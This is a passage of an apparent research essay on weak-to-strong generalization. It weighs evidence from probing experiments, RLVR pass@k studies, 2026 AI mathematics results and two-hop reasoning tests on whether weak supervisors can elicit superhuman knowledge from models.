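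In chess, accuracy without fine-tuning rose steadily with model size, which shows how much a model can already do on a task before it sees any labels. When training on a very weak supervisor's labels made a student worse, the student could outperform its supervisor only because of what it had learned from the chess games in its pretraining data.

### Image models that had never seen a label

Burns and colleagues ran one experiment to remove the leak. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier that names the correct category for 56.6% of pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. The students were two models pretrained with DINO, which trains a model to produce matching outputs for different crops and alterations of the same picture. Because DINO learns from pictures alone, the students had never seen a category label, and nobody can prompt them for one.

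The researchers had AlexNet label 40,000 pictures, froze the DINO models, and trained linear probes on their activations using AlexNet's labels. To get the ceilings, they trained probes the same way on correct labels. They tested everything on another 10,000 pictures.

| Student | Supervisor | Student trained on weak labels | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
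| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students clearly outperformed AlexNet. The stronger one gained more points (7.6 against 4.1) but recovered a smaller share of a much wider gap.

So weak labels can help a student outperform its supervisor by bringing out knowledge that the student never saw anyone express. This supports the optimists, but only to a limited extent, because the pictures still fall into visually distinct categories when the labels are removed. A model that learns to describe pictures efficiently will probably separate cats from lorries, for example, whether or not anyone names them. People can recognise these categories too, which is how ImageNet got its correct labels. Human choices also shaped the pretraining data, since DINO's developers used unlabelled ImageNet pictures that people had originally collected to illustrate the categories.

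Elicitation is also a slightly awkward description of what happened, because the DINO models already grouped similar pictures, but names such as "tabby cat" had to come from AlexNet's labels. Some of the gain may not depend on any latent knowledge beyond these groups, because a linear probe can't copy mistakes that its features don't capture, and AlexNet's errors may be fairly random relative to DINO's features.

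### Models part-way through pretraining

A more direct test would be to filter a subject out of the pretraining text and see whether weak labels could still elicit it. The nearest published experiment varies the amount of pretraining instead. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 154 copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, both open language models, saved at successive points in pretraining. Finished models with about a billion parameters supervised them. One task was to judge which of two replies is more helpful, and the other was to judge which is more harmless.

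The earliest students, including roughly the first 15 copies of Pythia, did not outperform their supervisors. Pythia's developers saved the early copies very close together, so those 15 cover only the first few per cent of training, when a model has barely learned to write sentences. It's unsurprising that such a model can't improve on a finished one. Accuracy then climbed past the supervisor's and levelled off, with some fluctuation, well before pretraining ended. This suggests that whatever these tasks require is common in ordinary text and quick to learn.

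Yao and colleagues also found that a student's success correlated closely with how well a linear probe could predict the right answer from the activations of the same copy of the model before it saw any weak labels. For Pythia on harmlessness, the probe's accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in student success and was a better predictor than the loss on pretraining text. But the students were also linear classifiers on frozen activations, and two linear classifiers trained on the same activations would probably do well or badly together even if one had noisier labels. The correlation might be much weaker for students trained by full fine-tuning.

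Their mathematical model bears more directly on leakage. It treats pretraining as finding the direction along which the data vary most, and the student starts fine-tuning from there. If that direction is close to the one the task depends on, the student can overtake its supervisor. In simulations, students that started with an alignment of 0.1 (where 1 is perfect) never did so, while those that started at 0.7 or higher did so quickly. Under this model, success depends on whether the task lines up with the main pattern in the pretraining data, so an abundance of relevant data isn't enough.

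Yao and colleagues conclude that pretraining is essential to weak-to-strong gains. Their proof partly assumes this, because it covers only tasks so hard that a student without pretraining learns nothing even from correct labels. Medvedev and colleagues proved that on easier tasks, a student with no pretraining can outperform its teacher. Still, the experiment makes it very likely that language models' gains on helpfulness and harmlessness depend on pretraining. It can't show whether those gains depend on having read human judgments of helpfulness, because every copy that had learned enough to succeed had read a great many of them.

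### When the student's own opinion is weak

Anthropic's automated study from April 2026 gives a better idea of what a very high PGR can depend on. Claude agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences, compared with 0.23 for human researchers. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The training data came from two public collections, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the test also included comparisons from two other sources.

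Wen and colleagues, who wrote the technical account, took care that a model couldn't solve the tasks by memorising its pretraining data. Answers could still have leaked in a broader sense, since human text is full of opinions about what makes a reply helpful. The score is also probably somewhat inflated, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and so were in effect choosing methods by their test results.

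Several of the agents' methods consult the student before trusting the supervisor. One of them, which reached a PGR of 0.78, works like this:

1. Ask the untrained student which reply is better, using several prompts and both orders, and record how strongly it leans each way.
2. Estimate how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of example, using its confidence and whether it agrees with the student.
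3. Combine the two with Bayes' rule to get a corrected label, and train the student on the corrected labels.
4. Repeat twice, with the trained student's predictions in place of the untrained student's.

Suppose the weak label favours reply B on a kind of example where the supervisor is right 60% of the time. If the student initially gives reply A a probability of 0.9, the corrected probability of A is

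$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6} \approx 0.86$$

so the method overrules the supervisor. If the student gives A only 0.52, the same calculation yields 0.42 and the weak label stands. A student with no clear opinion can't correct anything.

This seems to be why the method gained only a negligible half-point on Claude Sonnet 4. Wen and colleagues say the base model's preferences between chat replies were too weak to correct the labels. (Anthropic's summary calls the method tested on Sonnet 4 the agents' most effective, but the technical account identifies it as the one with a PGR of 0.78.) Something similar happened when the team moved the agents' second-best method from chat to other subjects. It reached 0.75 on maths but did harm on code. The method relies heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much worse on code.

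Both failures fit the view that these methods work by amplifying what the student already leans towards. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit Sonnet 4's preferences properly because they asked only for a one-letter choice between A and B. Letting the model reason first, or scoring the replies in full, might have produced a stronger signal. If so, the model had the knowledge and the prompt failed to elicit it. The result therefore shows that leakage isn't sufficient for the method to succeed, but not that the method can't work at scale. Human judgments of chat replies are about as well represented in pretraining data as anything, yet the team couldn't get usable judgments from a much stronger model with a simple question.

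One successful method didn't use the student's own predictions. An agent trained the student first on the half of the examples where the supervisor was most confident, then on all the examples at half the learning rate, and reached a PGR of 0.68. The student's pretraining must still have helped, but starting with the better labels also helped a lot.

### What the supervisor contributes

Weak labels could teach the student something new as well as elicit what it learned in pretraining. A small supervisor fine-tuned on correct labels for one task may well have learned things about that task that a larger general model missed. *Weak-to-strong* gains could then come from combining what the two models learned.

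*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses a mathematical model in which this happens. The student has a difficult, widely useful skill from pretraining, while the teacher has only an easier skill specific to the task. The student learns the easier skill from the teacher's imperfect labels, so it needs both pretraining and teaching to end up with both skills. If it trains for too long, it forgets the difficult one.

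Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for the same effect in language models. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained every pair on 15 of the original NLP tasks with the confidence loss. First they measured how similar each pair's answers were beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

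$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

For example, two unrelated models that each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. (The full measure uses the models' probabilities instead of just their top answers.)

Goel and colleagues found that students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. The accuracy gap explains much of this, since a supervisor much less accurate than its student will also give different answers. After controlling for that gap, the correlation was −0.35, which is statistically significant but accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation. They state that they haven't shown causation.

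Their other test divides the questions by whether the supervisor and the usual strong ceiling model answered them correctly. On questions the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, the weakly trained student was correct 71.9% of the time, which they attribute to elicitation. On questions the ceiling model got wrong and the supervisor got right, the student was correct 42.2% of the time, which they attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor.

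Those percentages understate the difference between the two contributions, because the second group of questions is much smaller. On average the supervisors scored 79.2% and the ceiling models 86.3%. Goel and colleagues put the combined ceiling, which also counts what only the supervisor knew, at 89.2%. So only the ceiling model got about 10 questions in 100 right, and only the supervisor got about 3 right. The weakly trained student got roughly 7 of the 10 and 1 of the 3. Averages over 180 training runs don't justify more precise estimates, but elicitation seems to contribute several times more than knowledge only the supervisor had.

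Neither attribution is quite secure. A student can be right where its supervisor was wrong because random label errors cancelled out, without drawing on any latent knowledge. It can also, by luck, be right where the ceiling model was wrong, since two training runs of the same model will disagree on some borderline questions. What the supervisors did teach also seems not to have generalized well, since on questions outside the training set, students more often gave the answers they had initially favored.

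Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that continues, this second source of gains may shrink, because AI supervisors will have less to teach their students that the students don't already know. Human supervisors might have more to teach, since their blind spots are presumably less like a model's, but none of these experiments used human labels.

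### How far "elicitation only" is right

Before any training on weak labels, Goel and colleagues' students already averaged 75.1%. Training on weak labels added 7.4 points and training on correct labels added 11.2, so weak labels gave about two-thirds of the gain from correct labels. The students had most of their final ability from the start, and most of their improvement over their supervisors probably came from elicitation. Describing the gains on standard NLP tasks as "only elicitation" is therefore mostly fair, though a modest exaggeration.

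Reward modelling is harder to judge. Pretraining seems necessary for the gains, but ordinary fine-tuning recovered only about a tenth of the gap in the original experiments, and the methods that did much better were tuned to one pair of small models. The students may have lacked some of the knowledge they needed, or the weak labels may have failed to elicit it.

Because of leakage, evidence for elicitation is not necessarily evidence about superhuman models, though optimists sometimes treat it that way. Showing that a student's pretraining data included many good answers to science questions makes it more likely that weak labels merely elicited what it had already learned, but it also makes the result less informative about knowledge that no one has written down. A pessimist can accept that nearly all of today's gains on language tasks are elicitation and still expect weak labels to fail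 on questions people can't answer. The optimist can point to the two DINO students, which were never trained on text, though people can check their categories by looking.

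## Will superhuman knowledge come from pretraining or from reinforcement learning, search and experiment?

There are at least four ways a model can learn something that nobody has written down. They differ in how likely people are to already have a concept for what the model learned, which they need in order to label examples of it.

A model can combine facts scattered through human text. One paper might report that a chemical blocks an enzyme and another that the enzyme drives a disease, without anyone having read both. The conclusion is new, but its parts already have names, so people can state it and label cases of it. Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems* quotes a report of a similar case. ChatGPT found a 2013 forum post in which the mathematician Noam Elkies solved a problem related to one posed by Paul Erdős, then wrote a different and more complete proof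 for a version of the Erdős problem.

A model can also train with automatic rewards, where a program checks each attempt. People have a concept for what the program checks, such as "passes the tests", but may not have one for what the model learns to detect during training.

In search, a system generates many candidates, scores them and builds on the best. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does this with computer programs, using a language model to propose changes. People write the scoring rule, so they know what the winning program is good at, but they may have no concept that explains why. The discovery may also exist only in the winning program. Developers then can't elicit it from the model unless they train the model on the search results, as they did with the game-playing program AlphaZero.

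Experiments add facts that reading and practice would not supply, such as how a new alloy behaves when hot. The measurements come in human units because people built the instruments, but the pattern behind them may not have a name yet. For example, farmers bred animals for useful traits for thousands of years before anyone had the concept of a gene.

Practice with automatic rewards is the best studied of the four, and researchers disagree about whether it gives a model any new knowledge.

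### Success in many attempts

The usual name for this kind of practice is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Most of the dispute concerns one measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts, its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds, is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

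Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@100. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and after training it solves the first half the time and the second never. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to 25%. Average pass@100 falls from 87% to 50%, because in 100 attempts the trained model will almost certainly solve the first problem but will never solve the second.

### The case that practice only sharpens

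*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern across mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The mathematics tests compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions of the same models trained with RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On one set of science and maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

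A base model could reach the right number by luck, through bad reasoning. The researchers therefore read the solutions to the hardest school maths problems that the models had solved. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one solution was properly reasoned. The researchers also checked, on only two competition problems, how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that it was already likely to write solutions of that kind. They concluded that RLVR gives a model no fundamentally new solutions but makes it find its existing ones more reliably, an effect researchers call sharpening.

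If they are right, RLVR is a form of elicitation, and not a very efficient one. Across six training algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. The rewards came from an automatic checker that compared answers with known solutions, so even with nearly perfect feedback, the trained model couldn't reliably solve many of the problems the base model solved occasionally. Pass@256 is a generous ceiling, though, since no training method could be expected to make a model reliably solve every problem it rarely gets right.

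Training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, by contrast, raised success at every number of attempts, which Yue and colleagues take as a sign that the model had learned new ways to reason. But a model that already surpasses everyone has no stronger model to learn from.

Several 2026 studies found sharpening too. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RLVR raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. The researchers attribute most of the benefit of short training to the model learning to lay out its work and present its answer properly. Longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

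Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked a one-billion-parameter model across 13 training checkpoints. They planted mistakes in worked solutions and trained linear probes to detect them. The probes' AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout, so the model's internal representation of reasoning mistakes apparently didn't improve. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta say the rise in pass@256 proves that the model already had the knowledge. The initial 94.5% is good evidence of that for most problems, but the rise is weak evidence against it, because the trained model solved some problems that the earlier one had missed in all 256 attempts.

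### Gains hidden by losses

Pass@256 falls when a model loses more problems than it gains, so a model whose score fell may still have learned to solve new ones. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) counted both losses and gains. Standard training lost 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve, and newly solved 5.4%. The paper treats the net loss as a sign of sharpening, but 5.4% is a lot if the training adds nothing new.

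*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why losses in pass@256 tend to outweigh gains. During training, a model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If even one succeeds, the model's success rate on that problem is probably high enough that pass@256 is already close to 1, so further training on it can barely raise pass@256. That training can still make the model favour fewer solutions, which hurts its performance on other problems. On two difficult test sets, training from the 5th to the 20th epoch raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

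They then trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on both of the test sets they used. The model never received a reward for a correct solution. Training could only make its wrong attempts less likely, so the correct solutions must have come from the possibilities that remained. This seems to me more like elicitation than discovery.

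Their full method, which concentrates training on problems the model rarely or never solves, raised pass@256 on a 2025 mathematics competition from 53.3% to 63.3%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is three problems. On the three larger test sets, the method roughly matched the base model.

### Longer training and combined skills

Other researchers reply that the training runs were too short. ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project, is the best-known attempt to run reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes both sides of the dispute and cites 2025 work in which trained models produced solutions absent from the base model.

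Another reply is that a model can learn to combine skills it already has. A model that can do two operations separately may be unable to feed the result of one into the other, and practice might teach it to. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of maths problems so that the second needed the answer to the first, trained models on the pairs, and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% when trained on single problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%. These are averages over eight attempts, so they don't show whether the base models could have solved the same chains in hundreds of attempts.

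In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) examined the solutions models produced when combining given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After training, the models succeeded with more numbers than they had practised on and with expression structures they had not seen, which suggests that they were reusing parts of earlier solutions.

But practice doesn't always teach a model to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), training on individual maths skills improved those skills, but not performance on problems that needed both common divisors and the roots of polynomials. Accuracy on problems that needed a new kind of strategy stayed near zero in most settings. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RLVR could extend chains of two sub-problems to chains of three to five, but only if the model had already seen worked examples of two-part chains.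 Without those examples, the model didn't improve at all, even though it had every individual skill.

### Controlling what the model has read

With ordinary models, nobody knows exactly which skills were in the pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025; a different Yue) removed this uncertainty in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by pretraining small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. Each problem was a short story about, say, animals in a zoo, and its difficulty was the number of operations needed to solve it.

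The models were pretrained on problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to problems of various lengths and tested pass@128, counting a solution as correct only if every step was right. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yang Yue's team had reported. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42%. This training also helped on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost never succeeded. Training on problems that were far too easy or too hard worked less well.

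A second experiment varied how much of the pretraining data used a particular kind of story. When these stories made up none or only 0.1% of the data, reinforcement learning did not transfer the model's skills to them. At 1% it did, even on problems that needed 20 operations, although the pretraining stories of that kind had all needed only two.

These models have 100 million parameters and do only arithmetic, so the exact thresholds won't carry over to a large language model. Still, the results make sense of the dispute. Practice seems to extend abilities that a model began to acquire in earlier training, and studies that test practice on familiar problems find little gain because the model has little room to improve on them.

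Zhang and colleagues suggest changing the practice problems as the model improves, so that it moves on to problems that were once out of reach. Even with the need for a foothold, many small extensions could take a model far beyond the human text it read in pretraining.

### What pass@k cannot settle

No number of failures shows that a model can't solve a problem. A model that succeeds once in 500 attempts on average has about a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. The base model may therefore have been able to solve some problems that look newly solved after training, and the trained model may still be able to solve some that it seems to have lost the ability to solve. But random typing would eventually produce any proof, so with enough attempts, any base model would count as already able to solve every problem. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) accordingly treats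 success over many attempts as a practical stand-in for varied reasoning, not as proof of new strategies.

A more basic problem for supervision is that pass@k relies on a checker to pick out the right answers. A model with a 2% success rate produces about two right answers in a hundred, which pass@100 counts as a success. On work that people can't check, they would have no way to find those two among the 98 wrong ones. Pass@k also doesn't measure whether the model itself can tell which answers are right. Bangera and Gupta's probes suggest that a small model has some internal sign of a reasoning mistake.

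Pass@k also doesn't show whether a solution depends on concepts that people share. A trained model could score higher by using familiar methods more often or by using a distinction nobody has named. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) looked for such changes inside models and found 13 internal features that had no measurable role in reasoning early in training but a significant one by the end. It presents four of them in detail, all with a clear human interpretation. That is mildly encouraging for the optimists, but researchers tend to choose interpretable examples to present, and alien concepts would be the hardest to recognise.

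### New mathematics in 2026

The clearest cases of AI systems going beyond known human work are now in mathematics. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used an internal version of it to work on open problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes results in areas from sphere packing to quantum complexity, and puts the total cost of finding them at roughly $2,000. People helped prepare the manuscripts, and the model translated each argument into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs.

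Some of these results built on recent human ideas. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Fournier-Facio thought two earlier papers had already made crucial progress towards one of them, the proof that non-sofic groups exist. He thought OpenAI's paper tried to credit those ideas properly but the company's publicity did not.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a much bigger result, a proof that the equations describing fluid flow can break down in finite time (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). Mathematicians had been trying to settle this question for about 90 years. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), some 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of $6–10 million. The Lean code compiles, and the mathematicians NPR interviewed generally accept the 166-page proof as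 correct.

They have also learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it was very hard to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that it doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine.

In October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that many but not all of the proofs have Lean versions, and that OpenAI warns the rest may contain errors. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one agent responding to one prompt, but it hasn't published the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating that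 claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate its results.

Independent tests are fewer, and their results are less dramatic. A round of results from First Proof, a set of research problems organised by mathematicians, came out in June 2026. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model got six or seven of the ten problems basically right. This round predates the August to October results, so it provides little evidence about the newest models.

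OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained the models, so it is unclear how much of this came from reinforcement learning. For an earlier model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, its researchers cited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation when answering. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) adds that they withheld the technical details. In September 2026, the company said its latest model had resolved more than 100 open problems "in less than a month of training", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. This suggests that training contributed a good deal, but doesn't show what kind of training it was.

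The Navier–Stokes effort also looks partly like search, since thousands of agents spent days trying approaches. Human work may have contributed too, because Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were close to a solution and had been using OpenAI's tools. Buckmaster told NPR he believes the company was tipped off to their approach, while OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (in the newsletter Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company could not initially rule out that de-identified data from their use had helped improve its models, but that there is no evidence their private work trained the model behind the proof. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the proof came from text, practice or search.

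### Whether human terms come with the knowledge

Weak labels could elicit what a model learned through practice just as they could elicit what it learned from reading, because they act on the model as it is when people apply them. The fact that knowledge came from reinforcement learning is therefore not enough reason to be pessimistic about eliciting it.

The timing of weak supervision matters because weak labels can't elicit what earlier training has removed or made very hard to reach, and models trained with RLVR fail on some problems that their base models can solve. The student models in Burns and colleagues' language experiments were base models, but a future supervisor may be working with a model that has already been through a lot of reinforcement learning.

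The source of a model's knowledge mainly affects whether the model also learns human terms for it. A model that learns a fact from text also learns how people state it, and often how they argue about it. An automatic reward shows only whether an attempt succeeded. If a model learns through practice to notice a warning sign in code that programmers have no name for, people can label the programs that crashed but not the warning sign.

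If practice mainly sharpens a model, so that it chooses solutions it could already have written in ordinary language, the model should keep most of the terms, which would support the optimists. Longer training is riskier, because a reward for correct answers doesn't require the model to keep reasoning in ways that people would recognise.

The Navier–Stokes proof complicates this, because human terms were available throughout. People posed the problem, and every step in the Lean version rests on explicit definitions. A computer could confirm that the proof was valid, but experts still struggled to say which ideas made it work. If they wanted to train a model to point out the important steps, they would know what they meant by an important step but would, for now, have very few labels they could trust.

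Experiments could take models further from human concepts than mathematics does, and they are the least studied of the four sources in this debate. Yue and colleagues say one possible reason RLVR produced nothing new in their tests is that the models did not interact repeatedly with an environment. A model that learned through such interaction could be right about a material or a cell for reasons that no text contains, and people would have to wait for further experiments to find out whether their labels had picked out the right thing.

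## Is superhuman knowledge stored in the model or computed when a question is asked?

Weak labels can only draw out an answer that is already in the model, and sometimes it isn't there yet. The number 8051 is the product of two primes. Does the smaller one exceed 80? Someone who has never thought about it can find out in a few steps. The nearest square above 8051 is 90² = 8100, which is 49 too many, and 49 is 7². So

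$$8051 = 90^2 - 7^2 = (90-7)(90+7) = 83 \times 97$$

and the answer is yes. Before taking those steps, the person could find the answer but didn't have it.

A linear probe, or any other classifier that acts in one step on a model's activations, can read only what the model has already computed. For example, a probe might be trained to detect whether a number is the product of two primes above 80. The number 8051 is such a product (83 × 97), but a model doesn't need to factor it when it appears as a house number. The activations contain the number, which determines the factors, but a weighted sum can't do the factoring. Even with perfect labels, the probe could learn only something that correlates with the answer, such as size. Size is informative because the smallest such product is 83² = 6889, so the answer is "no" for every number below that. But a probe that had learned size would treat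 8051 and 8057 alike, even though 8057 is 7 × 1151.

In this case, the truth isn't yet a feature of the model's activations, so it can't be made more salient. From the outside, this still looks like low salience, because training on the labels has selected a rival to the truth.

A correct answer doesn't show that the model computed it, either. 8051 is a popular textbook example for factoring methods, so a language model may remember its factors. Only 17 products of two primes below 10,000 meet the condition, which is few enough to memorise, but there are far too many 600-digit numbers to memorise the factors of each.

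### Three cases

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it runs through its layers once, which is called a forward pass. Any work it does before its first token has to fit into that processing. If it writes down intermediate results, it can use them in later passes. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) notes that theorists have proved limits on what transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can compute without written reasoning, and that these limits don't apply when the model can write out its reasoning.

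An answer can therefore be in one of three situations:

- **Stored.** The model learned the answer in training, such as the capital of Serbia. Weak labels only have to connect it to the output, which is the situation the optimistic argument fits best.
- **Computed in one pass.** The model combines things it has stored while it reads the question, for example to say whether the capital of Serbia is on the Danube. The answer exists only when the prompt sets off that computation. A probe can then read it from a late enough layer. Fine-tuning on weak labels can do more than a probe, because it can change which computations the model runs.
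- **Worked out at length.** The answer takes long written reasoning, search or tools. Weak labels on the model's immediate answers can elicit an informed guess at best. To get further, they have to elicit the work.

The students in Burns and colleagues' 2023 experiments answered without written reasoning. Their results are therefore evidence about the first two situations, but superhuman work may often involve the third.

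### Play with and without search

Researchers can see how much search improves a game-playing program by turning the search off and letting the network play alone. AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses those estimates to explore possible continuations. DeepMind (2017) describes the training as a loop in which the network plays with the help of the search, learns from the resulting games, and is then used in the next round of search. The full system won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

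AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 using its network alone. Taken literally, that gap of 2,130 points means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system. The network alone was roughly as strong as the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which had needed search to beat a professional. So a great deal of the program's superhuman skill was never stored in the network, even though the training was designed to put it there. Someone who probed the network for the best move would get the move a strong player might pick at first glance and miss the one the full system would find by searching.

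More training data can move more of the search into the network. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), a Google DeepMind team had the chess engine Stockfish 16 evaluate positions from 10 million human games, and trained transformers to predict its evaluations. The largest training set had 15.3 billion evaluations. The resulting 270-million-parameter network plays without looking ahead and reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in online blitz games, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). The team rules out memorisation and thinks the network learned an approximate version of Stockfish's evaluation. Stockfish is rated 3652, but on a different list, so the difference between the two ratings doesn't measure the remaining gap.

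Searching more doesn't always find what a network has stored. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which the engine Leela, using a transformer, reached a draw from a lost position by building a fortress, a defence that the opponent can't break down. Stockfish rated the position as overwhelmingly won after examining 11 billion nodes, and went on rating it as won for over 100 moves. (Leela searches too, but the researchers credit its network's grasp of the position.)

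### Language models without written reasoning

Researchers usually test what a language model can compute before it writes anything by asking it multi-step questions. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and asked where Russ's spouse was born. The training included 450 sets of facts with worked examples of such questions, and the test used another 243 sets for which the models had seen only the separate facts. The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly and did well when they could reason in writing, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

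The order in which the layers store the two facts doesn't seem to explain this failure. If a model stores Hay's birthplace in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, it identifies Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But facts stored at random would be in the right order about half the time, so accuracy should have been around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also trained the first fact into the lower layers and the second into higher ones to force the right order, and the model still failed.

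The models succeeded when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, or when one of them came from pretraining. So whether a model can combine two facts in one pass depends on how it learned them. A model can have all the premises without ever forming the conclusion, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to find that conclusion by probing.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens and found that scale helped only a little with questions that took one extra step to answer. Each question gave three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of one of the others. Guessing would score 33.3%. The best models scored about 50%, but adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

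Looking inside the model doesn't always reveal where it went wrong. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier analyses in which models retrieved the intermediate fact correctly but often failed to use it in later layers. By contrast, in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, probes failed to recover the intermediate answer from models that performed as if they had used it. Failing to find the intermediate answer with a probe is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't taken the intermediate step.

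All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Rohan Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026) tested OpenAI's newest model and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions he had made up. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to the number of letters in the surname of the inventor a certain city's airport is named after. He added reasoning steps by describing the city less and less directly, and he didn't let the models write out their reasoning.

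| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Adding that one step cut Astra's accuracy from 62% to 20%, even though all four versions have the same answer and Astra surely knows where Einstein was born. Whether Astra "knows" the answer depends on how much the question leaves it to work out. Both models scored zero on another of his prompts, a coded message with one worked example.

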